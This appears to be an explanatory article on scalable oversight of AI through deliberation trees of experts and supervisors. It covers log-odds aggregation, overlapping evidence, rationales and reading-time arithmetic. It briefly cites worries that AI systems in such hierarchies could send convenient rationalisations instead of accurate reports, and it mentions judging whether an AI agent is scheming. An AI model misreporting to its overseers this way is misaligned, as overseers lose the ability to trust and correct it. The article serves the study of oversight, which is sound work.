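# Scalable oversight by hierarchical aggregation of expert judgements

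## What problem is a tree of experts and supervisors meant to solve?

Hierarchical aggregation of expert judgements turns the opinions of many people or AI systems into one answer. Each small group of experts reports to a supervisor, who forms a combined view and sends it with an explanation to a supervisor one level up. That supervisor does the same with the views of several groups. There are fewer reports at each level, so the single supervisor at the top has only a handful to read. The method is relevant to AI safety because AI systems now produce more work than the people responsible for them can read, and some of that work is hard for those people to judge.

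Suppose a safety board must decide whether a company may release a new AI system. The board needs to know how likely criminals would be to use the system in a serious cyber attack within a year of release, and it has asked 729 experts. Some are people, such as network engineers and former intelligence analysts. Others are AI systems that have each gone through a share of the test records. Every expert sends in a probability and a page or two explaining it.

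A spreadsheet can average the 729 probabilities in a moment, but reading the explanations, at ten minutes each, would take each member of the board about 120 hours, or three working weeks. By the third week, few members would remember much of what they read in the first. Yet only the explanations would show the board that 200 of the experts had all relied on the same test, or that one engineer had noticed a hole nobody else looked for.

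Both obvious approaches are forms of flat aggregation, in which one supervisor or one formula combines all the reports at once. A formula that uses only the numbers discards the explanations, and a single supervisor who also reads the explanations runs out of time. A third option is a tree of supervisors. With groups of nine, three levels of supervisors cover all 729 experts, and the board at the top reads nine reports.

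### Attention is what runs short

People who work with AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) already have the board's difficulty. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) reports figures from a study of its own workforce by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. By August 2026, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Interactive sessions were idle about 80% of the time, waiting for a person to answer. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half of their working week.

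These numbers come second-hand from a software vendor's blog and describe one company whose staff use agents unusually heavily. The idle time is also weak evidence, because people may leave a session open while they are away. The reading figure is more relevant, because nobody with other work to do will spend half the week reading, even if it is possible.

People take shortcuts instead. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a 2026 study of developers who use software agents, found that they settled for good-enough supervision when they reviewed finished work. They treated the agent's plan as a stand-in for what it had actually done, and test results as a stand-in for correct code. They mostly skimmed the rest. The study describes these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair. But a safety board judging whether a release will end badly doesn't even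 have an equivalent of the developers' tests to fall back on.

One response to the shortage is to ration attention. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds, and so must decide which agents deserve scrutiny and when an agent should stop and ask. For the board, this would mean picking perhaps thirty of the 729 reports and trusting that the important ones are among them. In a tree, somebody reads every report, but the board has to rely on other readers' accounts of most of them.

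Researchers who study organisations have long asked how many workers one manager can effectively manage, a number they call the span of control. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies the question to AI, and says it is crucial to establish how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. The paper gives no number, and the management research it draws on suggests that the right span depends on the goal, the field of work and how much the organisation values reliability relative to cost. In a tree of experts, the span of control is the group size, meaning the number of reports each supervisor reads. The board's example uses nine only to make the arithmetic convenient.

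### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems reliably when they produce too much work, or work too difficult, for people to check directly. Writers do not always stress the same one of these two problems. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) stress difficulty. They want labels, reward signals or critiques that stay effective after AI systems have reached broadly human-level performance. The board's 729 reports are mainly a problem of volume, which a tree handles by dividing the reading among many people. A tree helps with difficulty only if the supervisors near the bottom can tell a good explanation from a bad one, which is far less certain.

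In this kind of tree, many experts assess the same claim, and each level merges the assessments from the level below into a smaller number. Other oversight schemes break a hard task down into easier pieces, as amplification does, or have opposing sides argue before a judge, as debate does.

The schemes could be used together. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper on handing alignment research to AI systems, observes that current oversight protocols assume a single person can give a clear and correct judgement on each piece of a divided task. That assumption fails for some pieces. The paper's example is judging how relevant a given experiment is to deciding whether a new AI agent is scheming, and competent experts may well disagree about that. When they do, splitting the task further won't help, and someone still has to combine the conflicting opinions. A tree of experts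 could do this, at least in principle.

### Beliefs, log odds and rationales

A belief here is a probability that a stated claim is true. The claim must be definite enough that someone could later judge whether it was true. "The system is dangerous" is too vague, but "criminals will use the system in a serious cyber attack within a year of release" comes close, once the board has decided what counts as serious.

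Probabilities are awkward to combine, so the mathematics here mostly uses log odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, p/(1−p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio.

| Belief | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 77% | about 3.3 to 1 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |

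Zero on the scale means complete uncertainty, and the values for a claim and its denial differ only in sign, as with 90% and 10%. The scale also shows how much evidence a change of mind requires. Going from 90% to 99% takes slightly more evidence than going from 50% to 90%, even though it is a change of only nine percentage points rather than forty.

The reason for using the scale is that evidence adds up on it. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing a piece of evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

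log odds after = log odds before + log likelihood ratio

Suppose a board member starts at 50% and a test report brings her to 77%. The report has added 1.2 to her log-odds. If a second finding is equally strong, and the two are independent given whether the claim is true, it adds another 1.2. Her total is then 2.4, or about 92%.

Now suppose instead that she gets the second finding from an expert who had only read the same test report. She has learnt nothing new and should stay at 77%. If she adds the 1.2 anyway, she counts one piece of evidence twice and ends up at 92% without justification. Evidence that several experts share is called overlapping information. In both cases two experts each say 77%, so she cannot tell from the numbers alone which case she is in.

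A rationale explains a belief and shows what evidence the belief rests on. Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) give rationales this role in *Tell Me Why*, the paper that introduced the deliberation tree. In their model, writing a rationale does not change the expert's belief, which already sums up everything the expert knows. The rationale benefits its readers, who can separate evidence they have already counted from new evidence.

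The roles in the tree also come mostly from that paper. The experts at the bottom hold the information, and they may be people or AI systems. A local supervisor reads the reports of one group and sends up a single combined report with one belief and one rationale. The root supervisor is at the top, and its belief is the tree's answer. The principal is the person or body that seeks the answer and sets the rewards. The principal can also be the root supervisor, as the safety board is in the example, if it has time to read the reports that reach the top. Srinivasan and colleagues consider language models well suited to the supervisor's role because the work is mostly analysing and summarising text.

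Group size and depth describe the shape of a tree, where depth is the number of supervisor levels. The board's tree has a group size of nine and a depth of three.

### Where the idea comes from

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examines twenty-nine directions of technical research for their bearing on the risk of human extinction. Direction 16, "interpretable hierarchical reporting", is based on a long-standing practice in large organisations. The chief executive of a company with thousands of employees has neither the time nor the technical knowledge to follow them all, so she meets a few managers, who bring her summaries she can understand. Each manager reviews other employees in a similar way. Critch and Krueger suggest building AI systems to serve as "middle management", producing reports that people or other AI systems can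 understand.

They call hierarchy a natural solution to scalable oversight and claim that the amount of supervision grows exponentially with the depth of the hierarchy. They give no data or derivation, but the arithmetic is simple. If every supervisor reads nine reports, one level of supervisors covers 9 experts, two levels cover 81, three cover 729 and four cover 6,561. In general, a tree with group size g and depth d covers g^d experts.

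The claim is correct, but the number of supervisors grows at the same pace as the number of experts. A tree of depth three needs 81 + 9 + 1 = 91 supervisors and a tree of depth four needs 820, so there is about one supervisor for every eight experts however deep the tree is. The tree keeps any one supervisor from having to read more than nine reports, but adding depth doesn't reduce the amount of supervision needed per expert. AI middle managers are probably attractive here because 90 extra human readers would cost the board much more than 90 runs of a language model. The number of supervisors also doesn't measure the quality of supervision, since an expert's report counts as supervised if somebody read it, however little of it reaches the top.

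Critch and Krueger did not know how to ensure that an AI system's report would reflect reality rather than offer a convenient rationalisation. They also worried that people in the hierarchy might privately fear a rare catastrophe but feel uncomfortable reporting it, in which case their fears would not affect the collective judgement. And an institution might build a readable reporting system but assign too few people to read the reports, either to move faster or to avoid accountability.

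The deliberation tree is more specific than Direction 16, in which the reports describe what a company or a set of AI systems is doing and can take any form. In the tree that Srinivasan and colleagues proposed in 2025, every report concerns the same yes-or-no question and consists of a belief and a rationale, and the participants earn rewards that depend on how the question turns out. A board that read an alarming sentence in one of its nine reports would want to ask about reports from further down the chain of command, as the chief executive in ARCHES can, but their proposal makes no provision for a root supervisor to do so.

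Srinivasan and colleagues intend the 2025 tree for large settings in which one supervisor cannot process all the rationales. They add that it may matter most where the burden of reading grows faster than the number of rationales. They do not mention AI oversight when describing the tree, but elsewhere in the paper they name scalable oversight as a possible use for a variant that can pay experts without ever learning the true answer. The paper's other link to AI oversight is its funding from an OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grant, part of a programme for outside research on aligning AI systems more capable than people.

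### How little there is on the exact scheme

The paper describes the deliberation tree in one paragraph, in a section on alternative designs. That paragraph appears to be all that anyone has published on the exact scheme. The paper's theorems cover a single group with a single supervisor, and the paragraph extends them to the tree with a short argument but no separate proof. It includes no simulation or experiment, and the paper leaves experimental validation to future work even for the single group.

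Later overviews have not filled the gap. In its discussion of scalable oversight, *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a 2026 framework for autonomous language-model systems, compares debate with two methods that train AI evaluators but leaves out trees of expert beliefs.

Two related approaches resemble a deliberation tree. In an experiment by Ought (2020), a research organisation, each participant saw one subclaim of a larger argument, with supporting quotations and rebuttals, and stated how likely it was to be true. A judge then assessed the main claim in light of its subclaims. Much as in a deliberation tree, the process began with probabilities and ended with a verdict, but the participants judged different parts of an argument, whereas the experts in a deliberation tree all judge the same claim. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, a 2025 proposal for tasks beyond any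 single expert, also pools the partial knowledge of many specialists, who may be able to say only that a certain answer is wrong. It combines their judgements with a statistical estimator and uses no supervisors or explanations.

Most of the evidence on how a deliberation tree would behave therefore has to come from voting theory, organisation theory, crowdsourcing, and experiments with groups of people or of language models. How well this evidence applies varies. For instance, a theorem about committees that vote yes or no may explain much about how errors build up from level to level, but it leaves out the rationales.

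## Why should experts report their reasons as well as their probabilities?

Suppose the board starts at even odds on whether criminals will misuse the new system, and hears from two experts. Both have read the same study of earlier releases, which is worth +1.0 in log odds. Expert A also has her own evidence, worth +0.5, and Expert B has separate evidence against misuse, worth −0.3. A therefore reports log odds of 1.5 (82%), and B reports 0.7 (67%).

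Adding the two reports counts the study twice and gives 2.2, or 90%. The correct total is 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, or 77%. Double-counting also moves the board in the wrong direction when it hears from B. After hearing A alone, the board should be at 82%. B adds only a reason to worry less, yet B's report raises the board's probability to 90%.

Averaging the log odds would give 1.1, or 75%, which is close to the correct answer only by luck. If B's own evidence had been worth +0.5, like A's, both would have reported 1.5, and the average would also have been 1.5, or 82%. The correct total would have been 2.0, or 88%.

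A better formula won't solve the board's problem, because the numbers don't show which evidence is shared. Bara (2026) calculates the smallest possible error for a simple case in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*. When two reports are both "yes" and each is right 70% of the time, the correct probability of "yes" is 70% if one report is a copy of the other and 84.5% if they rest on separate evidence. Any fixed rule will be off by at least seven percentage points in one of the two cases, even if the reader knows exactly how accurate each report is.

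Treating reports that share evidence as independent does more damage as the number of reports grows, and AI systems can produce many reports with little effort. Bara had a small language model read short memos about the revenue of invented companies, up to 32 times per memo, and pooled the estimates as if each rested on separate evidence. Ranges meant to contain the true figure 95% of the time did so 94% of the time with one reading, but only 26% of the time with 32 readings of the same memo, because the extra readings narrowed the range while hardly improving the estimate. When each of sixteen reports came from its own memo, treating them as independent did no harm.

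### Evidence in pieces

Srinivasan and colleagues built their model around this problem. They treat each expert's information as a sum of atoms, where an atom is everything known to one particular set of experts and to nobody else. The three atoms in the example are the study, which A and B both hold, and one private finding each. A reader can learn only the sum from an expert's belief but can learn the separate atoms from a rationale, so a reader who has seen A's rationale counts only the −0.3 in B's. The board can therefore use B's reasons to separate old evidence from new only if it also has A's reasons to compare them with.

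Three parameters describe a group. The first, τ (tau), measures how much each expert knows. One expert's evidence moves the log odds up by τ on average if the claim is true, and down by τ if it is false. With τ = 1 and even prior odds, a typical expert moves from 50% to about 73% when the claim is true.

The overlap parameter ρ (rho) is the share of an expert's information that any one colleague also has. The model uses the same ρ for every pair of experts. At ρ = 0.5, expert A already knows half of what expert B knows.

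Knowing how much each pair shares does not settle how much a third or fourth expert adds, because the experts may all share the same thing or each pair may share something different. That is the job of α (alpha), which sets how fast new information runs out as more experts report. The first expert's information is all new. Expert t, for t of 2 or more, contributes a new share of

(1−ρ)^(1 + (t−2)α)

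With α close to zero, every expert after the second adds nearly as much as the second did. This happens when all the overlap comes from one document that everybody has read. With α = 1, each expert adds 1−ρ times as much as the one before.

### What the rationales add

The three main theorems about aggregation compare two readers of the same t experts. Both readers belong to a single group rather than a whole tree, reason perfectly, and know τ and ρ.

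Theorem 1 covers the reader who sees beliefs only. Her best policy is to add up the evidence in the reports and multiply the total by 1/(1+(t−1)ρ). If the claim is true, she can expect her log odds to rise by

tτ / (1 + (t−1)ρ)

She is already much more careful than a board that simply adds the experts' log-odds. She knows that experts of this kind usually share half their information, so for A and B she would divide the total of 2.2 by 1.5 to get 1.47, or 81%. That is closer than 90% to the correct 77%, but it is still too high because her discount suits the average pair of experts, and this pair relied unusually heavily on the study they shared.

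Theorem 2 covers the reader who has the rationales as well as the probabilities. She can see each expert's new contribution and add them up, so her expected rise is τ times the sum of the new shares. By Theorem 3, with two or more experts, this is larger than the expected rise for a reader who has only the probabilities, unless ρ is 0 or 1.

With ρ = 0.5, τ = 1 and four experts, the expected rise without rationales is 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6. With rationales and α = 1, the new shares are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which add up to 1.875. With α = 0.5, they are 1, 0.5, 0.354 and 0.25, which add up to about 2.10.

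| Number of experts | Beliefs only | With rationales, α = 1 | With rationales, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.875 | 2.10 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| Very many | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.71 |

The gain from rationales looks enormous when measured in experts. At α = 1, four experts with rationales move the reader as far as fifteen without. At α = 0.5, four with rationales move the reader further than any number without, since beliefs alone can never take the reader past 2.00. The gain in probability is more modest. For a reader who starts at even odds, log odds of 1.6, 1.875 and 2.10 correspond to 83%, 87% and 89%.

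The ceiling in the middle columns comes from chance errors that all the experts share. A study can mislead by chance, and if every expert has read it, every report contains the same error. Averaging more reports removes the experts' private errors but not the study's. When experts report only their beliefs, the ceiling is τ/ρ. A reader who also has their rationales can count the study as one piece of evidence, with whatever error it contains, and keep adding private findings for as long as the experts have any. At α = 1, the private findings run out so quickly that she reaches the same ceiling, only sooner than she would without rationales.

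A larger move away from the prior would be nothing to celebrate if it came from overconfidence. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore also prove that, whenever ρ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the reader with rationales earns a better expected score for accuracy. (They use the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.)

When ρ is 0 or 1, the reader only needs to know ρ to combine the reports. If ρ = 0, the experts share no evidence, so she can add their reports as they stand. If ρ = 1, every expert has seen the same evidence, so one report gives her all the information.

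Between the extremes, the gain depends on the pattern of overlap as well as its size. Suppose three analysts share three tests so that each has read two, and each pair has one in common. Adding their reports counts every test twice. Halving the sum gives the right answer, so rationales add nothing, even though ρ is 0.5. Srinivasan and colleagues mention this kind of pattern but set it aside, because additional experts bring no new information once their number passes 1/ρ. It is a special case, but it suggests that rationales are useful when the overlap is uneven or the reader doesn't know its pattern. The board is in that position, because 200 of its 729 experts rely on one test and what the others rely on is unknown.

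### How well the assumptions hold

The model assumes that all the experts start from the same prior and that everyone knows it, which isn't true of real experts. If B had started at 30% instead of 50%, the same evidence would have brought him only to 46%, and a board that assumed he had started at 50% would have read worrying evidence as mildly reassuring. A rationale that mentioned his starting point would prevent this mistake, so the case for rationales is probably stronger for real experts than it is in the model.

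When experts disagree about what a piece of evidence means, their rationales spread interpretations along with facts. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026) studies a mathematical model in which agents blend one another's interpretations of the evidence as well as their beliefs. When one of the hypotheses is true, sharing interpretations as well is never better than sharing beliefs alone, and it is strictly worse if the agents observe different data. The agents in that model blend by formula and never evaluate the interpretations, so the result should concern readers who don't evaluate them either, such as a local supervisor who adopts an expert's reading of a test merely because the expert wrote it down.

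Theorem 3 also assumes that the reader without rationales knows ρ. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) considers experts who do not know how their information overlaps and who try to pool it by exchanging beliefs over several rounds. If one expert has ruled out one possibility and a colleague has ruled out another, their conclusions in the second round depend heavily on whether they think the two possibilities overlap. In complicated problems, the result may be almost arbitrary. The paper therefore looks for a method that returns the pooled evidence explicitly, together with the probability. If this argument is right, Theorem 3 may understate the benefit of rationales, because it compares them with a belief-only reader who is better informed than any real one.

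The assumption that signals follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution matters less. It keeps the formulas simple, and Bara, who derives the same discount of 1/(1+(t−1)ρ) for a different problem, stresses that the discount is exact only for this family of models. The errors of Bara's language model had heavier tails, with about four times as many extreme misses as a normal distribution would produce. But a perfect reasoner who sees the pieces can always do at least as well, on average, as one who sees only their sum, whatever the distribution, so only the size of the gain is uncertain.

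A more serious assumption is that rationales reveal overlap perfectly. An expert may write a persuasive rationale without naming the study it rests on. Bara tested a program that tried to count sources by comparing the wording of explanations. Changing the explanations' vocabulary raised its count by 1.4 sources on average, while raising the true number of sources from one to four changed the count by only 0.04. The test was deliberately harsh, because Bara built the explanations from templates that left out the content of the individual reports, and a reader who finds the study cited by name should do far better. Still, it shows that differences in wording are not a reliable guide to how many sources experts used. A supervisor needs rationales in which experts name their sources, and in a tree, supervisors also need to keep those names when they shorten rationales to pass them up.

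Some overlap won't appear in any rationale, even an honest one. Two data sets may come from the same population without either analyst knowing it. Copies of one language model share their training and tend to make the same mistakes, and their explanations may not show this. In Bara's experiment, the errors in repeated readings of one memo had a correlation of about 0.72. According to the discount formula with Bara's estimates, 200 readings of a single memo carry about as much information as 1.2 readings of separate memos. If the reading errors had been independent, the figure would have been 3.

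The last assumption is that readers use rationales as Bayes' rule requires. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, come closest to testing this. They gave three language-model agents 375 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, each with up to 30 documents. All three agents received the half of the documents most relevant to the question, and each remaining document went to only one agent. For a question with 30 documents, each agent would read 15 shared documents and 5 of its own. The agents forecast, read one another's forecasts and forecast again.

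Li and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.178 when they exchanged numbers and rationales. When they exchanged only numbers they scored 0.211, slightly worse than the 0.206 they scored with no exchange. Another agent's estimate reflects documents the reader hasn't seen, and Theorem 1 shows that an ideal reader gains from it. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they explain the worse score with a theoretical argument that exchanging bare estimates can only lose information. The experiment suggests that these agents failed to extract that gain from bare numbers but could use an explanation.

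The comparison supports rationales, though the scores vary between runs. The same system averaged 0.189 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The gap of 0.033 between numbers and rationales is well outside that spread, but the study's smaller differences are not, such as the rise to 0.193 when all the agents saw every document. Li and colleagues also did not switch rationales off at each level of overlap, which a proper test of Theorem 3 would need, and their agents formed one small group with no supervisor.

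Reading other people's reasons can also do harm. In *POIROT* (2026), language-model agents tried to work out which part of a multi-agent system had caused a failure. When they read one another's self-assessments, they became more unanimous in all nine configurations, and they converged on the most visible component instead of the one at fault. In one system, for trading, sharing made a correct verdict wrong in about half the cases and corrected a wrong one in none. The agents kept their own suspects and added one another's, in effect looking for components that had behaved oddly rather than the one that had caused the failure. A safety board could similarly shift from judging whether an attack is likely to checking whether any report contains something alarming. According to the study, its result may not carry over to other tasks. There is evidence of a related problem in people, however.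 Experiments by Enke and Zimmermann in 2019, which Bara cites, found that people systematically double-count information from common sources.

### Correcting for overlap without reasons

Rationales take time to read, and experts will want payment for the effort of writing them. If a formula could correct for overlap well enough from the probabilities alone, the board could do without rationales.

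The best-known correction is extremizing, which means averaging the forecasts and then pushing the average further from the prior. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely before any flips. An expert who sees one flip come up heads should put the chance of heads at 2/3. If two experts see separate flips and both come up heads, each expert says 2/3 and so does the average, but the right answer is 3/4 because together they have seen two heads. If both experts saw the same flip, 2/3 is correct and extremizing would be a mistake. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses this contrast to show that the right amount of extremizing grows as the overlap in the experts' evidence shrinks.

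*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) works out how best to combine forecasts of yes-or-no events. As the overlap in forecasters' information falls from complete to none, the best rule changes smoothly from plain averaging to one that gives much more extreme probabilities. In one example, the best combined forecast rises from 2/3 to 4/5. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts need little extremizing when they come from a team working closely together, and a lot when they come from widely different sources.

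Theorem 1 is itself an extremizing rule. It multiplies the average shift in log odds by t/(1+(t−1)ρ), which for four experts is 4 when they share nothing, 1.6 when they share half and 1 when they share everything. So the board must know the overlap before it can choose the multiplier. A history of similar questions can supply a typical value, but the board can't learn from it that 200 experts read the same test on this question.

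A fixed correction can help one language-model forecaster and hurt another. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a forecasting system that combines several runs of a language model with web search. Stretching the system's combined forecasts made them more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling, a standard correction of this type, to a newer forecaster and made its Brier score 1.7% worse.

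Yuan and colleagues also trained a supervisor model to reconcile forecasts on related questions, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1% and by at least 5%. The supervisor improved the Brier score by 9.3% when it could read the forecaster's reasoning, but by only 2.7% when it couldn't. Reconciling related questions differs from combining several experts' answers to one question, so the figures don't transfer directly to a tree. But the supervisor's position is similar, and most of its benefit disappeared without the reasons. A language model given the same job without this training made the score 4% worse.

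Another approach is to ask each expert for a second number, a prediction of what the others will report. Palley and Soll proposed a method called pivoting in 2019, which uses these predictions to infer what information the experts share. In the opening example, suppose A and B each know that the other has read the study but have no idea what else the other has found. Each would predict that the other will report about 1.0. Subtracting that prediction from their own reports of 1.5 and 0.7 gives private evidence of +0.5 and −0.3, so the board can recover the correct 1.2 without reading their reasons. This works because there is one shared study and both experts know it is shared. When many sources partly overlap, or experts can't guess what their colleagues have read, one extra number from each expert can't provide all the missing information.

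A related rule for people, called surprisingly popular, picks the answer that more respondents choose than the respondents predicted. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, adapted it to language models. They estimated the models' predictions from correlations between the models' answers over many questions, rather than asking for them. This takes little compute and needs no answer key. In their setting the rule was no better than majority voting. They attribute this to the rule correcting a bias that is much weaker in capable models than in human crowds, which commonly underestimate how many others will know the right answer.

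Ai and colleagues beat majority voting with other rules that use the same kind of information. If the accuracy of each model is known, the best weight for its vote on a two-way question is the log odds of its being right. A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one model of the first kind outvotes five of the second. But the basic version of this result assumes that the models' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, and overlapping information undermines that assumption. Ai and colleagues extend their theory to cover dependence, and the patterns they use can reveal that two models usually err together. Detecting this still requires a long record of both models answering the same questions, and an engineer whom the board consults once has no such record.

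## How does a deliberation tree work, and how much time does it save?

In a deliberation tree, the experts in each group report to their supervisor in turn. Every group at every level follows this procedure, which Srinivasan and colleagues call a deliberation mechanism.

### One group, one report at a time

In the earlier example, experts A and B share a study worth +1.0 in log odds and have private findings worth +0.5 and −0.3. The supervisor starts at even odds.

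A reports first. She gives log odds of 1.5, or 82%, and writes a rationale that names the study and describes her own finding. The supervisor reads the report, moves to 82% and tells the principal.

Before B reports, he reads A's report and checks the supervisor's current belief. He finds the study in A's rationale, so he adds only his own −0.3 and reports 1.2, or 77%. On his own he would have said 67%. Each expert states a belief that already takes the earlier reports into account, so the supervisor never has to add up opinions that rely on the same study. She moves to 77%, and the next expert reads both reports before writing a third. Once the outcome is clear, the principal pays the supervisor for accuracy and each expert for improving the supervisor's belief.

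Rationales take effort, and some experts would rather send only a number. The supervisor therefore announces in advance that she won't change her stated belief in response to a report without a rationale. If her stated belief is 77% and expert C sends only the number 95%, she stays at 77% and C earns nothing, even if C knows more than anyone else in the group. She may also ignore a rationale that doesn't fit the reported belief, such as a page of reassuring findings submitted with a belief of 95%.

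The rule has a gap because it freezes only the supervisor's stated belief, and only for one turn. Neither she nor the next expert has to forget the 95%. If D then sends a proper rationale, the supervisor may state everything she now believes, including what she took from C's number, and D gets the credit. This isn't a problem in the theory, where every expert writes a rationale, but a real group would have to decide how to handle it.

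In the model, the supervisor has little else to do. If the experts are truthful and reason perfectly, the latest expert's belief already combines all the evidence, so she adopts it. A supervisor of real experts would also have to check that B had recognised the study and left it out of his addition. In a tree, she has to write up the group's reasons as well.

### Joining the groups

With 729 experts in groups of nine, 81 groups go through this procedure at the same time. When a group finishes, its local supervisor submits her combined report as an expert in a group of nine local supervisors. A higher supervisor reads the nine reports one after another, following the same rule about missing rationales. There are nine higher supervisors, and each sends one report to the board at the root of the tree.

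Suppose A and B's group ends at 1.2, and its combined rationale lists the study and the two private findings. Another group has also read the study and has one finding of its own, worth +0.4, so it ends at 1.4. The correct total is 1.6, or 83%. Adding the two groups' beliefs would count the study twice and give 2.6, or 93%, so someone has to notice that both combined rationales include the study.

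Srinivasan and colleagues don't make clear whose job that is. The other group's supervisor might hand in her group's own 1.4 and leave the overlap to the higher supervisor, or she might first read what A and B's supervisor sent up and hand in 1.6. An expert at the bottom would read first, and the reading loads below are calculated as if supervisors do too.

The paper has no theorem or experiment for the tree itself. It also doesn't specify how large the groups should be or which experts should be grouped together, though both choices affect how much work the tree saves.

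### Other versions of the procedure

The simplest change is to merge the supervisor and the principal, as happens at the root of the board's tree. The principal must then commit to ignoring reports without rationales and to stating her true belief after every report that has one. The board might find it hard to disregard an unexplained "95%" from the country's best-known security engineer, and experts who expect the board to accept such reports have less reason to explain themselves. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest a separate supervisor when it is doubtful that the principal would keep this commitment, or when her time is too valuable.

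Another version is a prediction market, in which traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. This market has only two participants. The principal runs an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and will take either side of a trade, and the supervisor trades against it on the experts' behalf. Suppose a contract that pays a dollar opens at 50 cents. After A's report, the supervisor buys until the price reaches 82 cents, and after B's, she sells until it falls to 77. She makes no trade for C.

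The experts earn the same as under the ordinary payment rule, so the market makes little difference by itself. It would matter more if experts could send money with their reports, an extension the paper suggests. They would then choose how much to stake, while the supervisor would still decide which trade their reasons justified.

For questions whose true answer is never revealed, Srinivasan and colleagues propose a version that stops at random, with the same small probability after every report, and treats the final belief as the truth. Random stopping would slow a tree down, because a level can't finish until its slowest group does. If each group stopped with probability 1/9 after every report, it would hear nine reports on average, but the slowest of 81 groups would typically hear about 43.

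Language models can serve as supervisors or experts. A model supervisor could keep a running summary of the rationales, so that each new expert would read one document instead of all the earlier reports. Srinivasan and colleagues also expect that nobody would need to pay an AI supervisor for accuracy, which assumes that it would do the job faithfully without payment. Expert models could have general or specialised knowledge, and the principal could pay for their information as it would for a person's.

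### Reading and waiting

If all 729 experts reported to one supervisor in a single queue, she would have to read 729 reports. Each expert would also have to read every earlier report, up to 728 for the last in the queue. That averages 364 reports per expert, or 265,356 readings in total.

In a group of nine, the corresponding total is 0 + 1 + 2 + ... + 8 = 36 readings. The tree has 91 groups, one for each supervisor, so the total for the whole tree falls to 3,276. Experts at the bottom do 2,916 of these readings, and supervisors do the other 360 when they read one another's reports before sending up their own.

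In total, supervisors read slightly more reports addressed to them, 729 + 81 + 9 = 819 instead of 729, because they have to read the combined reports as well as the originals. But the tree divides this work among many supervisors. The busiest read nine reports from below and eight from colleagues, which takes just under three hours at ten minutes each.

The tree also saves time. A single queue takes 729 rounds, since only one expert reports at a time. In the tree, the 81 bottom groups work in parallel and finish after nine rounds, the next level takes nine more, and the root's group takes another nine, for a total of 27. If a round lasts a day, the board has its answer in just under four weeks instead of two years.

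This comparison overstates how much time the tree saves, because nobody would run a queue of 729 experts. More likely, everyone would write at once and one supervisor would read every report, which would take her about 120 hours. A tree in which everyone writes at once would need nine readings at each of three levels, or four and a half hours from start to finish. That is still 27 times faster, but the tree's supervisors would have to find all the overlaps themselves. The payment rule would also need to change, because it rewards each expert for improving on the previous report.

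Other group sizes give different figures:

| Group size | Levels | Supervisors | Reports supervisors read from below | Reports the root reads | Readings of colleagues' reports | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 364 | 1,092 | 3 | 1,092 | 18 |
| 9 | 3 | 91 | 819 | 9 | 3,276 | 27 |
| 27 | 2 | 28 | 756 | 27 | 9,828 | 54 |
| 729 (no tree) | 1 | 1 | 729 | 729 | 265,356 | 729 |

Groups of three are the fastest and require the least work from each reader, but they need one supervisor for every two experts. Groups of 27 need only 28 supervisors but take twice as long as groups of nine.

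The table leaves out the time it takes to write the combined reports. If writing one takes as long as w rounds, groups of three need 18 + 5w rounds, groups of nine need 27 + 2w, and groups of 27 need 54 + w. Of these sizes, groups of three are fastest if writing a report takes less than three rounds, groups of nine if it takes between three and 27, and groups of 27 if it takes longer.

The figures also assume that a combined report takes no longer to read than an expert's. If supervisors instead leave nothing out and the experts' evidence never overlaps, each report that reaches the board is as long as 81 originals, and the board has as much to read as it would without the tree. Counting the time to read one original as one unit, the three levels of reading, one after another, take 9 + 81 + 729 = 819 units. One person could read all the originals in 729. If each combined report is three times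 as long as each of the reports that went into it, the total is 9 + 27 + 81 = 117 units. Nearly all the time the tree saves therefore depends on supervisors writing short reports.

### What economists have learnt from firms

Economists have studied a similar problem in firms. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treats managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judges a hierarchy by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to reach a decision after information arrives.

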